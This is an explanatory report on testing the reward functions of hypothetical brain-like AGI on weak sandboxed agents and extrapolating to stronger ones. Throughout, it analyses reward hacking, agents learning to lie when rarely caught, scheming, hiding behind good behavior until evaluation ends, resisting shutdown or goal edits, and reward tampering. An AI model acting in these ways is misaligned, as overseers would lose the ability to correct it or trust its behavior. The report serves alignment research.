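# Testing reward functions on subhuman brain-like agents and extrapolating to superhuman ones

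## Brain-like agents and the proposal to test their rewards early

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is a hypothetical general AI that would learn and plan using methods like those of the human brain. This report uses the term as Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, does in his extensive writing on the subject. Such an AI would learn mainly by reinforcement. Its programmers would write a reward function, which is code that scores what happens to the agent, and the agent would learn from those scores. The same code can run in a weak agent or a strong one, so some researchers want to test reward functions on weak agents before anyone builds a strong agent around them. They would run these tests in a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can act without affecting the outside world.

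### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result, and receives a number called the reward, which is computed by the reward function, $R$. It then adjusts itself to collect more reward later. The usual objective is to maximize the expected sum of all future rewards, with distant rewards counting a little less than near ones. The agent learns how to earn reward by trial and error, without being shown.

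Since reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it, most agents also learn a value function, $V$, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Take a newcomer to a town whose only innate drive is hunger, and suppose that this drive pays 10 points for eating when hungry and nothing for anything else. The newcomer walks through the door of a restaurant, sits down and eats. A standard method called temporal-difference learning then moves the value of each situation toward the reward that followed plus the value of the next situation:

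$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\{\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\}$

Here $s$ is a situation, $s'$ is the next situation, $r$ is the reward received between them, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later reward. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half, $\gamma$ is one and every value starts at zero. After the first meal, the value of sitting in front of the food is 5 and the value of standing at the door is still 0. These values rise to 7.5 and 2.5 after the second meal, and to 8.75 and 5 after the third. Value spreads backward from the food to the door, even though the reward function hasn't changed and still contains nothing about restaurants.

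A model-based agent also learns a model of the world, which it uses to predict the consequences of an action before taking it. Our newcomer can now consider going to the restaurant while still at home. The value function $V$ evaluates this plan, since the newcomer hasn't eaten yet and the reward function has nothing to score. The reward comes only after the meal turns out good or bad, and it is then used to correct $V$ for next time.

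The reward function nevertheless directs the whole process, and a very small edit to it can change the outcome completely. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by reinforcement. It gets better and better at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but better and better at losing if the signs are swapped, which at Othello amounts to mastering a different game. Byrnes also points out, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), that a program of this family keeps producing random output forever if its reward is always zero.

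### Byrnes's picture of the brain

Byrnes thinks that the human brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that AI researchers have not yet invented. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives a plain account of the theory, which divides the brain into two interacting systems. The larger one, the learning subsystem, consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts with almost nothing useful and builds a world-model, plans and predictions from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It issues rewards and triggers reflexes. Its rules amount to the brain's reward function, whose components are the innate drives, such as pain, hunger, curiosity and sympathy.

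The hypothalamus has no built-in representation of restaurants, yet the rules evolution gave it can lead someone to want to visit a particular one. Byrnes explains this with a set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes the current thought as input and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. One might predict salivation. Another, the value function, predicts how rewarding the thought will prove overall. After a few good meals, just thinking of the restaurant is enough to trigger both predictions.

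In an AGI of this design, programmers would write the steering part by hand, and the learning part would again start nearly empty. Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, where the programmers can put any reward function they like. So "brain-like" refers to how the system learns and plans, and a brain-like AGI could have none of the human drives.

It is still unclear how much of this is true of actual brains. As evidence for the theory, the Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types sit in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would look for elaborate innate rules. The same essay calls the theory far from validated in its details. Byrnes writes that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably deny that the cortex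 learns from scratch. The proposal to test reward functions does not depend heavily on this dispute, because it needs an AI with an explicit reward function and a learned value function, and engineers could build one even if the brain turned out to work differently. If the neuroscience is wrong, however, that would weaken any argument that draws conclusions about machines from animals or people.

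### Two ways to get the wrong agent

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes illustrates it with an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to follow the course, but their reward function counted points, and the boat collected plenty of them by spinning in circles while on fire. The mistake was in the reward code, not in the learning. A programmer could make the same mistake with the hunger drive. If they want a well-nourished agent but reward sweetness on the tongue, they may get an agent that consumes only syrup.

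Goal misgeneralization means learning a goal that fits the reward seen in training but departs from it in new situations. The fault is in the value function, and the reward function may be exactly what the designers intended. Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. The brain's reward function would score the drug very high, but they stay away because the value function, which judges plans, scores the plan of taking it low. An alcoholic may even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which comes close to editing one's own reward function.

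Avoiding the drug is sensible, but the equivalent behavior in an artificial agent is a failure for the programmer who wrote the reward function and expected the agent to pursue what it rewards. Such an agent avoids the reward and may tamper with the code that produces it, and the programmer can no longer predict from the code what the agent will try to do.

An agent that keeps learning tends to correct ordinary errors in its value function. If the restaurant hires a bad cook, the newcomer goes once more, eats badly, and likes the place less. This doesn't happen in the drug case, because the person never takes the drug and so never receives the reward that would change the estimate. Correction also comes too late after an irreversible action. Byrnes's examples are an agent that copies itself out of its developers' control and an agent that rewrites its own reward function.

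Today's developers handle both kinds of failure with what Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop. They train the agent, watch it, and if it does something they did not intend, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. For the boat, they might add rewards for passing waypoints along the course. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of Byrnes's series that he revised in January 2026, calls this loop a great approach for now. The loop depends on agents that cannot yet foresee being switched off and plan around it.

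### The proposal

The natural response is to do the debugging early, while the loop still works, and to carry the result forward. Write $L$ for the learning method, $E$ for the environment, and $c$ for capability, meaning how well the agent learns, plans and acts, whatever it is trying to achieve. Training then yields an agent with some behavior $B(R, L, E, c)$. The proposal runs as follows:

1. Fix the reward function $R$ and the learning method $L$.
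2. Choose a level $c_0$ at which an agent could do no serious harm even if it wanted to.
3. Train agents of rising capability in a sandbox, up to $c_0$, and observe how each behaves.
4. Use the observations to predict the behavior of agents with $c > c_0$, and build those agents only if the prediction is acceptable.

The third step is a capability sweep, which tests the same reward in increasingly capable agents. With hunger as the reward, the testers would watch an agent that can barely find the restaurant door, one that compares menus, and one that books a table a week ahead. They would then use these observations to try to predict the behavior of an agent capable enough to run the restaurant or take it over.

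The notation simplifies some things. Capability is not really one number, and an agent that is superhuman at chess still counts as subhuman here if its general ability to learn and plan is far below a person's. Fixing $L$ has to mean that the rules of learning stay the same while the network, the memory, the training time or the planning time grows. If the developers switch to a better algorithm halfway, they have changed $L$ as well as $c$, and the earlier observations are weaker evidence. $R$ may also change. Byrnes expects that a powerful agent will need a curiosity drive while it is young, and that its programmers should turn the drive off once the agent is intelligent enough, since a very able agent might satisfy its curiosity at human expense. To keep $R$ fixed, they would have to write the switch-off into the code from the start, and weak agents would never reach the point where it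 applies.

The value function is not fixed, since each agent in the sweep learns its own. The environment $E$ also changes, because a strong agent that does useful work will do it outside the sandbox. The prediction therefore has to hold across a change in $E$ as well as an increase in $c$.

If a weak agent already behaves badly, the developers have learned something about $R$ with little difficulty and can change it. Good behavior by every weak agent is informative about strong agents only to the extent that the pattern continues above $c_0$. Most of the disagreement is about this inference from weak agents to strong ones.

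The idea is appealing because the reward function is a small part of the source code that people can read, argue over line by line, and install unchanged in an agent of any size. A brain-like AGI's world-model, by contrast, would hold millions of unlabeled learned entries and would keep changing as the agent ran. The reward function has also had little study relative to its influence. Byrnes reckons that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest on how to maximize it. Testing a range of reward functions on small agents would at least be an inexpensive way to start.

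Jacob Cannell centered a plan for safe AGI on sandbox testing in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), which calls for many evaluations of simulated agents as they grow more intelligent, to develop "alignment scaling theories". Cannell would take the most promising designs beyond subhuman level to human level and perhaps slightly past it, still inside the simulation. Byrnes strongly favors sandbox testing before deployment but doubts that it is enough, because the same starting code might produce a well-behaved AGI in the sandbox and a dangerous one when it has access to the real world.

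### Where things stand in late 2026

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense. The leading AI systems are language models that developers first train to predict human text and then train heavily by reinforcement, and they already outperform people at many tasks. Byrnes wrote in early 2026 that the language models of the time were far from able to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Models have improved quickly since then, so a test of that sort may not distinguish them from brain-like AGI for long. The difference that matters for reward testing is that a language model takes much of its behavior from the text it learned to predict, whereas a brain-like agent would get its motives only from its reward function and its experience.

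Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be sooner or later. Developers may never need it if language models and their descendants can do everything people want from AI, as many researchers believe. David Silver and Richard Sutton, pioneers of reinforcement learning, instead expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. They suggest building rewards out of measurable quantities, such as heart rate, sleep and step counts for a user who wants to get fit. Byrnes objects that an agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker.

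Researchers have no brain-like AGI to examine, so they have to draw their evidence from animals, people, language models, and small reinforcement-learning agents in games and simulations. Each of these differs from the hypothetical agent in its reward, way of learning or level of ability, and those differences could matter.

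## What stays constant when only the reward code is fixed

The case for testing early depends on the fact that programmers can install the same reward function in an agent of any size. Keeping the code fixed means that a given event always earns the same number of points. It does not mean that the same events keep happening. Write $d_c(s)$ for how often an agent of capability $c$ ends up in situation $s$. The average reward it collects is then

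$\sum_s d_c(s)\,R(s)$

and only $R$ stays constant across a capability sweep. A stronger agent gets into different situations, and those are the ones it learns from.

The programmers will not have thought of every way an agent could earn reward. *The technical alignment problem* mentions a program that learned to survive forever at Tetris by pausing the game. The code that scored survival was the same before and after the program discovered pausing, and it would have passed any test that used a player too weak to make that discovery.

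A stronger agent also comes up with new plans, which the value function has to evaluate before the reward function has scored anything like them. Byrnes thinks it does this by matching pieces of the new plan to older ones that earned a reward. A waiter who has only carried plates, for example, has little relevant experience for evaluating a plan to buy the restaurant. Having new ideas is a large part of intelligence, so the value function is least reliable on the kind of plans that most distinguish a strong agent from a weak one.

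Motives can even change without any new reward, because the value function assigns value to concepts, and concepts change as the agent learns. Byrnes imagines an agent that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, concludes that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives above rocks. The example is deliberately silly, but people who lose their religion also find that some of their old goals no longer make sense.

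### A lie that pays once the agent is good at it

Suppose a restaurant employs an agent as a waiter. Some evenings the fish is a day old, and a diner asks whether it is fresh. If the agent lies, the diner buys the fish and the agent earns 2 points, but it loses 10 if the manager finds out. If the agent answers honestly, the diner doesn't buy the fish and the agent earns nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the manager finds out, the expected reward for lying is $2 - 10p$.

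| Chance of being caught | Expected reward for a lie | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −4 | honesty |
| 40% | −2 | honesty |
| 25% | −0.5 | honesty |
| 10% | +1 | lying |

The sign changes at $p = 0.2$, even though the reward code stays the same. If more capable agents are harder to catch, testers who work through the first three rows will see three honest waiters, whose behavior gives no hint that the fourth will lie. The steady climb toward zero in the middle column is a warning sign. But honest waiters tell no lies to measure, so the testers would have to script some at each level of capability and count how many the manager catches.

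A heavier penalty lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. With a gain of 2 points and a penalty of 100, lying still increases expected reward whenever the chance of being caught is below 2%. A more capable agent may also gain more from each lie. If the gain rises from 2 points to 5 while the penalty stays at 10, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%.

An agent can start lying without becoming a better liar if it gets better at judging whom to lie to. Suppose that a third of the diners know nothing about fish, and that the manager discovers 10% of the lies told to them and 85% of the lies told to everyone else, for an average of 60%. A waiter who can't tell the two groups apart expects −4 from a lie and stays honest. A waiter who can tell them apart expects +1 from lying to the ignorant diners and −6.5 from lying to the others, so he learns to lie only to the ignorant ones. The reward code,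 the diners and the manager are the same in both cases.

Luck also affects what an agent learns. If the manager catches the first lie told by the waiter in the bottom row of the table, the reward for that lie is 2 − 10 = −8. With a learning rate of one half, the value of lying drops from 0 to −4, while the value of honesty stays at 0. If the waiter always picks the option with the higher value, it never lies again and never learns that lying is rewarded on average. About one in ten such waiters would end up honest this way, so a tester who trains only one agent at each level could easily be misled.

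These numbers are invented to illustrate that behavior can reverse even when the reward code stays fixed. Only experiments can show how often this happens in real agents.

### Two rules that fit the same record

Suppose the manager catches every lie during training. The agent might learn "do not lie" or "do not get caught lying". Both rules fit the training record perfectly, because they differ only on lies that nobody would discover, and the record contains none. Byrnes calls this ambiguity in the reward signal. Many value functions fit all the rewards so far but differ in new situations. One of them, "I like it when the reward signal arrives", fits any record.

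People have variously predicted that powerful AIs will want reward itself, act on a patchwork of context-dependent habits, or have some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. According to *The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, an AI with any of these motivations could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors, so its training scores would not be enough to tell which one it had.

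Perfect detection is the best case. If the manager misses one lie in ten, the record starts to favor the wrong rule, "do not get caught". An agent that treats all lies alike does best by expecting the average reward, which is −7. It is then off by 1 point for each of the nine lies the manager catches and by 9 points for the one the manager misses. An agent that can tell in advance which lies the manager will catch can expect −8 for those and +2 for the others, and be right every time. A weak agent can't tell them apart and gains nothing from the wrong rule, so the pull toward that rule grows with capability.

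In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that an agent won't necessarily settle on the simpler rule, because learning algorithms readily learn exceptions that predict reward. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man can learn that ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue. He also doubts that honesty is the simpler rule. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he notes that "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects agents to learn the second rule first, because it is tied to the other person's annoyance, which they observe immediately.

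### The argument that behaviorist rewards lead to scheming

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, including points in a video game and human ratings of a chatbot's answers. The waiter's reward is too, since it depends on sales and on what the manager discovers.

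He argues that in a brain-like AGI all such rewards eventually lead to scheming, which means pretending to be cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do something terrible. An agent that never finds a chance still counts as a schemer, so the claim is about what the agent wants. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent can learn to want to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them and losing reward for it.
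2. No supervisor catches every violation, especially the subtle ones.
3. Training therefore rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless I can get away with it" consistently, and over time the agent's motivation shifts to the second rule.
4. The habit spreads from small cases to large ones. Flattery shades into manipulation, and failing to mention a borderline problem shades into covering one's tracks.
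5. A sufficiently capable agent notices that a secret copy of itself, free on the internet and gathering money and computing power, would help with almost anything it wants.

Byrnes says the basic case is not conclusive. Reinforcement learning often fails to find the most rewarding strategy, particularly in an environment as complicated as the real world. The third step seems sound for any agent that can predict when it will be caught. The fourth is more speculative because it depends on how far a habit spreads, which can't be determined by calculating rewards.

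An obvious countermeasure is to use honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that developers set up to catch the agent and penalize it. Byrnes favors using them as a check but doubts that they change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the front door is open. The prisoner has learned which attempts fail but still wants to get out. This comparison seems a bit too easy, since prisoners already want to be free when they arrive, while a new agent has no particular desires. It holds only if undetected rule-breaking has already been rewarded often enough for the agent to like it. Using honeypots from the first day of training might prevent that in a weak agent, but they would presumably be less effective once the agent could recognize them.

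A better objection comes from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the agent. A human overseer who isn't scheming would supervise the training of a slightly stronger assistant, which would then help supervise the next one, and so on. In the discussion below the scheming essay, Byrnes accepted this as a valid counterargument and revised the text. He now grants that AI assistants might keep a comparably powerful agent from getting far toward flagrant scheming. He still holds that the assistants would miss some violations, so the agent would go on learning to avoid getting caught.

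In the restaurant example, Christiano's idea means hiring a sharper manager for each sharper waiter, so that the chance of being caught stays at 60%. A lie would still earn −4 on average, though a waiter who can choose when to lie may still find some lies worth telling. The reward function would also no longer be fixed, because the overseer is part of what computes the reward, so $R$ would differ at every level of the sweep. A good result with a weak overseer and a weak agent would then be evidence about the strong pair only if the overseer improves as much as the agent does, which the testers would have to establish separately.

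Byrnes also considers making sure that the agent lacks the competence to think of sneaky strategies. He agrees that this works in principle, but doubts that such an agent could do much to protect the world from more dangerous ones. This is a problem for testing, since subhuman agents in a sandbox may behave well because they lack that competence.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity is the familiar example in machine learning, and Byrnes thinks it makes matters worse. He is more hopeful about two drives he believes are innate in people, which he defines in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is feeling good and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend is thinking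 about you. It makes people want their friends to admire them, and it develops into pride.

Adding a crude form of sympathy to the waiter shows why this might help. The waiter now loses 3 points whenever it believes it has cheated a diner, whether or not anyone finds out. The expected reward for a lie becomes $2 - 10p - 3$, which is −1 even if the waiter conceals lies so well that its chance of being caught is zero.

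Byrnes gives a more colorful version in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. A supernatural being offers him a cup of bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that vaporizes a planet of happy aliens, so far away that their light could never reach us. Nobody would ever know. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant to him. An agent with a behaviorist reward gets no such immediate penalty from the thought.

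Reward code can't look up whether the agent believes it has cheated someone. *Social drives 1* (2025) uses spiders as an example of how a brain might get around this. Innate circuits can detect a big spider in view, but they can't directly detect the belief that one is behind the sofa. If the brain issued a penalty only for visible spiders, people would learn to feel better by shutting their eyes. Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor upstream of the reward trains on visible spiders, generalizes to thoughts about hidden ones, and triggers a real penalty for those too.

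He thinks sympathy works in a similar way. Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch signal when a person is present, and a learned predictor trains at those times. When no one is present, the predictor stops updating but still responds to thoughts about people. That would explain why most people do not gradually unlearn their concern for absent friends.

So the reward now passes through something the agent has learned. In place of $R(s)$ there is $R(s, m, \theta_c)$, where $m$ is the agent's current thought and $\theta_c$ stands for what the predictors have learned in an agent of capability $c$. The programmers fix the form of this function, and experience fills in the rest. Let $q$, between 0 and 1, be how strongly the waiter's predictor responds to the thought of a cheated diner. The expected reward for a lie is

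$2 - 10p - 3q$

If the manager will never find out, honesty is the better choice only when $q$ is above two thirds. With a 10% chance of being caught, the lie is worth −2 if the predictor responds fully and +0.4 if $q$ falls to 0.2. The sign can again change without anyone editing the reward code.

$q$ can fall in several ways. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy fails in people. They may not be paying attention to the sufferer, may not see the sufferer as a person, may see an enemy, may see someone unimportant, or may wrongly believe that the sufferer is fine. Sympathy hurts, so people also have a motive to let it fail, and often they just look away. The waiter could likewise spend its time thinking about the tip, or persuade itself that day-old fish is fine to serve. It isn't obvious whether greater capability makes this better or worse, because a stronger agent understands more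 accurately what it is doing to the diner but probably also has more ways to avoid dwelling on it.

Approval Reward raises a similar doubt. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. If honesty depends on that image, it might disappear in an agent that can't imagine getting caught. But he also worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him when he is sure he is right. That looks more like pride in being honest than fear of being found out. He concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power but do not do so automatically. Coming across as honest is easier to learn than being honest, because how the agent comes across predicts people's immediate reactions.

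All this rests on one researcher's introspection and on a theory of brain circuits set out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, science has not yet identified the neuron groups he thinks distinguish friends from enemies. For an artificial agent, one option he considers is to have it watch many videos of people. Programmers would then search its world-model for its concepts of human emotions and label them so that the reward code can refer to them. But each agent in a capability sweep would form its own concepts, so two agents with identical source code could receive different rewards for the same act, and someone would have to find and check the labels again for each agent.

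### Drives that change on purpose

Some designs call for the drives to change as the agent develops. Byrnes, for example, plans to switch curiosity off, which he expects to help the agent's abilities eventually. It is hard to know when to do this, so programmers may have to find the right moment by trial and error. He admits he has no great answer to how they could do that safely with agents that might be trying to deceive them.

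Testers could switch curiosity off early in some weak agents to see what the remaining drives do. The experiment would be useful, but its result would be ambiguous, because a weak agent without curiosity may learn very little and might then be harmless only because it never discovered anything harmful to do.

The agents in Cannell's sandbox plan go through a larger change, from self-empowerment to altruism. Empowerment here loosely means having many future options. A young agent seeks options for itself, which gives it a reason to learn about its surroundings. An older agent is supposed to care about the values or empowerment of others, which it can do only after learning to model them. A sweep that stopped before this change would mostly test self-interest.

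Byrnes raises problems with the later goal in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). An agent that wants people to have as many future options as possible may not want them to use up those options on things they enjoy. Cannell answers that the agent could aim at people's empowerment on a schedule, with a learned discount rate and a learned model of what people want in the short term. That might well help, but it adds two more learned components where the testers had hoped for fixed code.

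### When value learning should stop

A programmer who worries that the waiter will learn to lie as it improves might try freezing its value function early. At the 60% stage, a lie has an expected value of −4. If the waiter stops updating its desires then but keeps learning facts, it should still dislike lying after becoming good at it. Byrnes calls an agent over-sculpted if learning has fitted its desires so closely to the reward function that it exploits the function's mistakes, and under-sculpted if learning stopped too soon and left it with desires that do not carry over to new situations.

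Freezing everything at one moment is too crude, in his view. If the agent learned "do not get caught" first, freezing preserves the wrong rule. Even if it learned to dislike lying, the dislike is attached to whatever it understood by lying at the time. A waiter that learned not to make false statements about fish may later write a menu that misleads everybody without stating anything false. Its frozen desires don't determine whether that counts as lying. People in this position consult their moral feelings about the new case, but the frozen waiter has no new reactions of that sort to learn from.

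If learning continues, however, the agent keeps moving toward whatever the reward function actually rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the choice of whether to let learning continue as a dilemma in which both options are unacceptable. Byrnes leans toward letting it continue, partly because human values already work that way.

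In 2025 he suggested that selective pauses, like the one in the sympathy predictor, were part of what makes people kind. By 2026 he thought he had overstated the connection, since pausing alone produces things like phobias and risk aversion. The reward protects the aliens because it depends on the right thing, the belief that they are happy.

The stopping rule matters for testing because it affects how predictable the agent is. Someone who reads the code for an over-sculpted agent can at least ask which strategies would score highly. An under-sculpted agent's desires depend on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps on the random seed used in training. Testers would need many agents at each capability level, all with the same stopping rule as the strong agent they plan to build. The strong agent might also try to stop its own learning to protect the goals it already has.

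### When fixed code would be enough

Othello is close to the ideal case. The rules determine every legal position and who has won, and no player can hide the result from the code that scores it. The reward has no learned parts and no drives that switch on or off. If weak programs get better at winning under this reward, we can reasonably expect stronger ones to win more.

An agent deployed in the world would have to meet the same requirements in harder circumstances. Its reward must not depend on what it can conceal. In the waiter's case, either the manager must know about every lie or the waiter must be penalized for the thought of cheating. Any learned part of the reward has to stay reliable as the agent improves, so testers would measure $q$ at every capability level, especially where the agent would gain from a lower $q$. All planned changes to the drives, and the end of value learning,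 need to come early enough for the sandbox tests to cover them.

New situations are the hardest requirement because testers can't list in advance everything a stronger agent will encounter or think of. They need some reason to expect that the reward will still produce the motives they want. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes distinguishes two uses of a sandbox. Developers can start with a theory of why their agent should turn out well and use the tests to check it, or they can adjust the design until the agents behave. He wants to get as close as possible to the first, because a theory helps developers see which failures to probe for. The formula for the waiter is a very small theory. It identifies the detection rate and the strength of the sympathy predictor as the quantities to test, and gives the values at which behavior should flip.

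Cannell replied that people may want theory but mostly settle for tinkering, which is how deep learning made most of its progress. But tinkering only works on failures that the developers notice, and the manager misses 90% of the most capable waiter's lies.

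## Failures that need a competent agent

A reward function may have a flaw that weak agents never reveal because they lack the ability to exploit it. The waiter who learned to lie only had to get better at judging diners. Other failures require plans that run for months, a good model of the people running the test, or an understanding that the agent is a program those people can edit. Testers who know which ability a failure requires can at least check whether their agents ever had it.

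### Long plans, new options and changed concepts

Suppose a restaurant's agent earns points for good reviews. A weak agent learns to be polite and to bring the food while it is hot. An agent that can plan a year ahead might buy the better restaurants nearby and close them, so that diners have nothing better to compare its restaurant with. The steps take effort and earn no points until the end, so the agent has to work out the whole plan in advance, because trial and error will hardly ever find it. If a loophole takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options for each move, a random attempt succeeds about once in a trillion tries.

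A weak agent can also fail to find much shorter plans. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to change an agent's goal so that it accepts shutdown, and includes tests in a gridworld, a small simulated board of tiles. In one configuration, agents could earn a large reward by accepting a shutdown signal on a particular tile. When the signal did not come, the best strategy was to keep stepping back onto the tile until it did, but the agents walked on to their goal. Their reward encouraged them to seek out shutdown, which is also a fault, but nobody could have learned that by watching them.

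Some failures appear only when an agent has options that didn't exist during testing. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who built human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to leave many descendants. She gave them drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to injury, then debugged the design on groups of people in Africa until they behaved as she intended. Ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception would have surprised her. People later invented these by having ideas, judging which ones made sense, and building on those.

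Testing cleverer individuals would not have helped Ev much. Her subjects were already about as intelligent as people are now but lacked the knowledge people have since accumulated. Likewise, an agent in a sandbox could match its successor in raw learning ability without showing what the successor will want after years of invention.

The agent that read a philosophy book and stopped valuing human lives above rocks went through what Byrnes calls an ontological crisis, which can only happen to an agent that learns enough to outgrow its concepts. *The technical alignment problem* gives a less exotic example, in which an agent's goal is to do what its programmer wants. The agent first assumes that she has a single consistent set of wishes, then learns that her wishes conflict and change with context. The wording of the goal hasn't changed, but it isn't obvious how the agent will now interpret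 it. An agent too weak to learn this never faces the problem, and may look perfectly obedient throughout the test.

### How the debugging loop breaks down

Developers could still repair all of these faults if they noticed them in time and the agent let them. Byrnes's debugging loop of training, watching, switching off and editing assumes both. The loop works on a boat in a video game because the boat doesn't know it has developers. It behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, can't keep itself running, and has no preference about being replaced.

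An agent that plans well in the real world can foresee the whole procedure. Byrnes describes one that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to change its goal. Its value function gives a low score to letting her do so, because the agent predicts that a cure would then be less likely. Tricking her into leaving the goal alone gets a higher score. The agent doesn't need to fear death or dislike the programmer to plan this way. Byrnes compares such planning to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed.

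To plan around shutdown, an agent must know that people can switch it off, predict how that would affect its goal, and have some way to influence whether it happens. A subhuman agent in a sandbox may lack all three, in which case its record of never resisting would be very weak evidence that a superhuman agent wouldn't resist.

The same reasoning applies to most goals that concern the future. Agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying on, keeping their goals unchanged, and gaining money and influence. Theorists call this instrumental convergence. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one permanent outcome, while staying on leaves a choice of nine others. An agent that ranked the ten outcomes at random would prefer shutdown only one time in ten.

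In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that avoiding shutdown is far from disempowering humanity, and that Turner and colleagues suggested the link without arguing for it at length. Programmers also don't pick reward functions at random. Byrnes thinks the tendency comes from caring about the state of the world weeks or years ahead, and that a brain-like AGI could mix such preferences with others, as people do. He doubts that an AI without such preferences would accomplish much.

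Observation stops being informative once the agent can predict what its observers want to see. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses this as situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about one's own circumstances, such as how supervisors will react and how they are training the system. An agent with this ability could behave well most of the time and exploit its reward only where it expects nobody to notice. Early attempts may be crude and easy to detect, but if developers penalize them, it becomes hard to tell whether later agents are better behaved or just exploit the reward more subtly.

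How far ahead the agent looks also matters. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent with the wrong goal, which can either pursue that goal during training and be corrected, or behave well until training ends. Suppose, for illustration, that pursuing the wrong goal is worth 1 point per evening and that a test lasts 30 evenings. If the agent pursues it during the test, the testers edit the agent after the first evening, so it gets 1 point. If it waits, it can pursue the goal every evening after the test, which is worth $\gamma^{30}/(1-\gamma)$ with a discount factor of $\gamma$ per evening. Waiting is therefore better for the agent when $\gamma^{30}/(1-\gamma) > 1$.

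| Discount factor per evening | Value of waiting | What the testers see |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | the wrong goal |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | the wrong goal |
| 0.95 | 4.3 | good behavior |
| 0.99 | 74 | good behavior |

All four agents have the same wrong goal, and the testers can correct only the two that look ahead the least. A longer test would catch some of the others, but a patient enough agent could outlast a test of any fixed length.

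Simple systems can sometimes produce the same pattern without any planning. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behavior during evaluation and resume it afterward. This pattern came from selection, whereas a more capable agent would produce it through foresight. An evolved response like this presumably depends on a fixed cue, so testers could expose it by varying the evaluation. They would have much more trouble exposing an agent that understands what an evaluation is for.

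Byrnes expects the debugging loop to keep producing better demonstrations and larger profits until agents reach some level of capability, and then to fail abruptly. He thinks a capable agent would hold back until it was reasonably confident of winning, as people tend to do before launching a coup.

### From unable to unwilling

An agent that could defeat the loop would be acceptable if it didn't want to. *The technical alignment problem* describes a "terrifying handoff" between two reasons for safety. Early in training, the agent's motives are random, but it is too incompetent to interfere with the process that shapes them. By the time it is competent enough to interfere, it has to understand and endorse that process. Byrnes would love a system that even a highly intelligent and motivated agent could not interfere with, but he does not consider it realistic.

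One way to interfere is reward tampering, which *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) divides into changing the reward function and manipulating its inputs. An AI waiter might alter the code that counts its points or the sales records that code reads. To do either on purpose, it has to know that its reward comes from a physical process it can change.

An agent needs more self-knowledge to interfere with its own value learning. In a brain-like agent, credit for a reward goes to the concepts the agent holds responsible for it. An agent that understood this could influence what it learns by controlling what it thinks about.

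An agent may easily come to want to protect its goals. Byrnes argues that an agent that wants to obey the law will probably want to keep that desire, since keeping it would obviously lead the agent to obey the law. An agent with a bad goal would protect it for the same reason. People often wish to be rid of a desire, and he thinks this almost always involves pride or shame about how others see them. An agent with Approval Reward might therefore turn against some of its own motives, which could help or hurt its programmers, depending on which motives.

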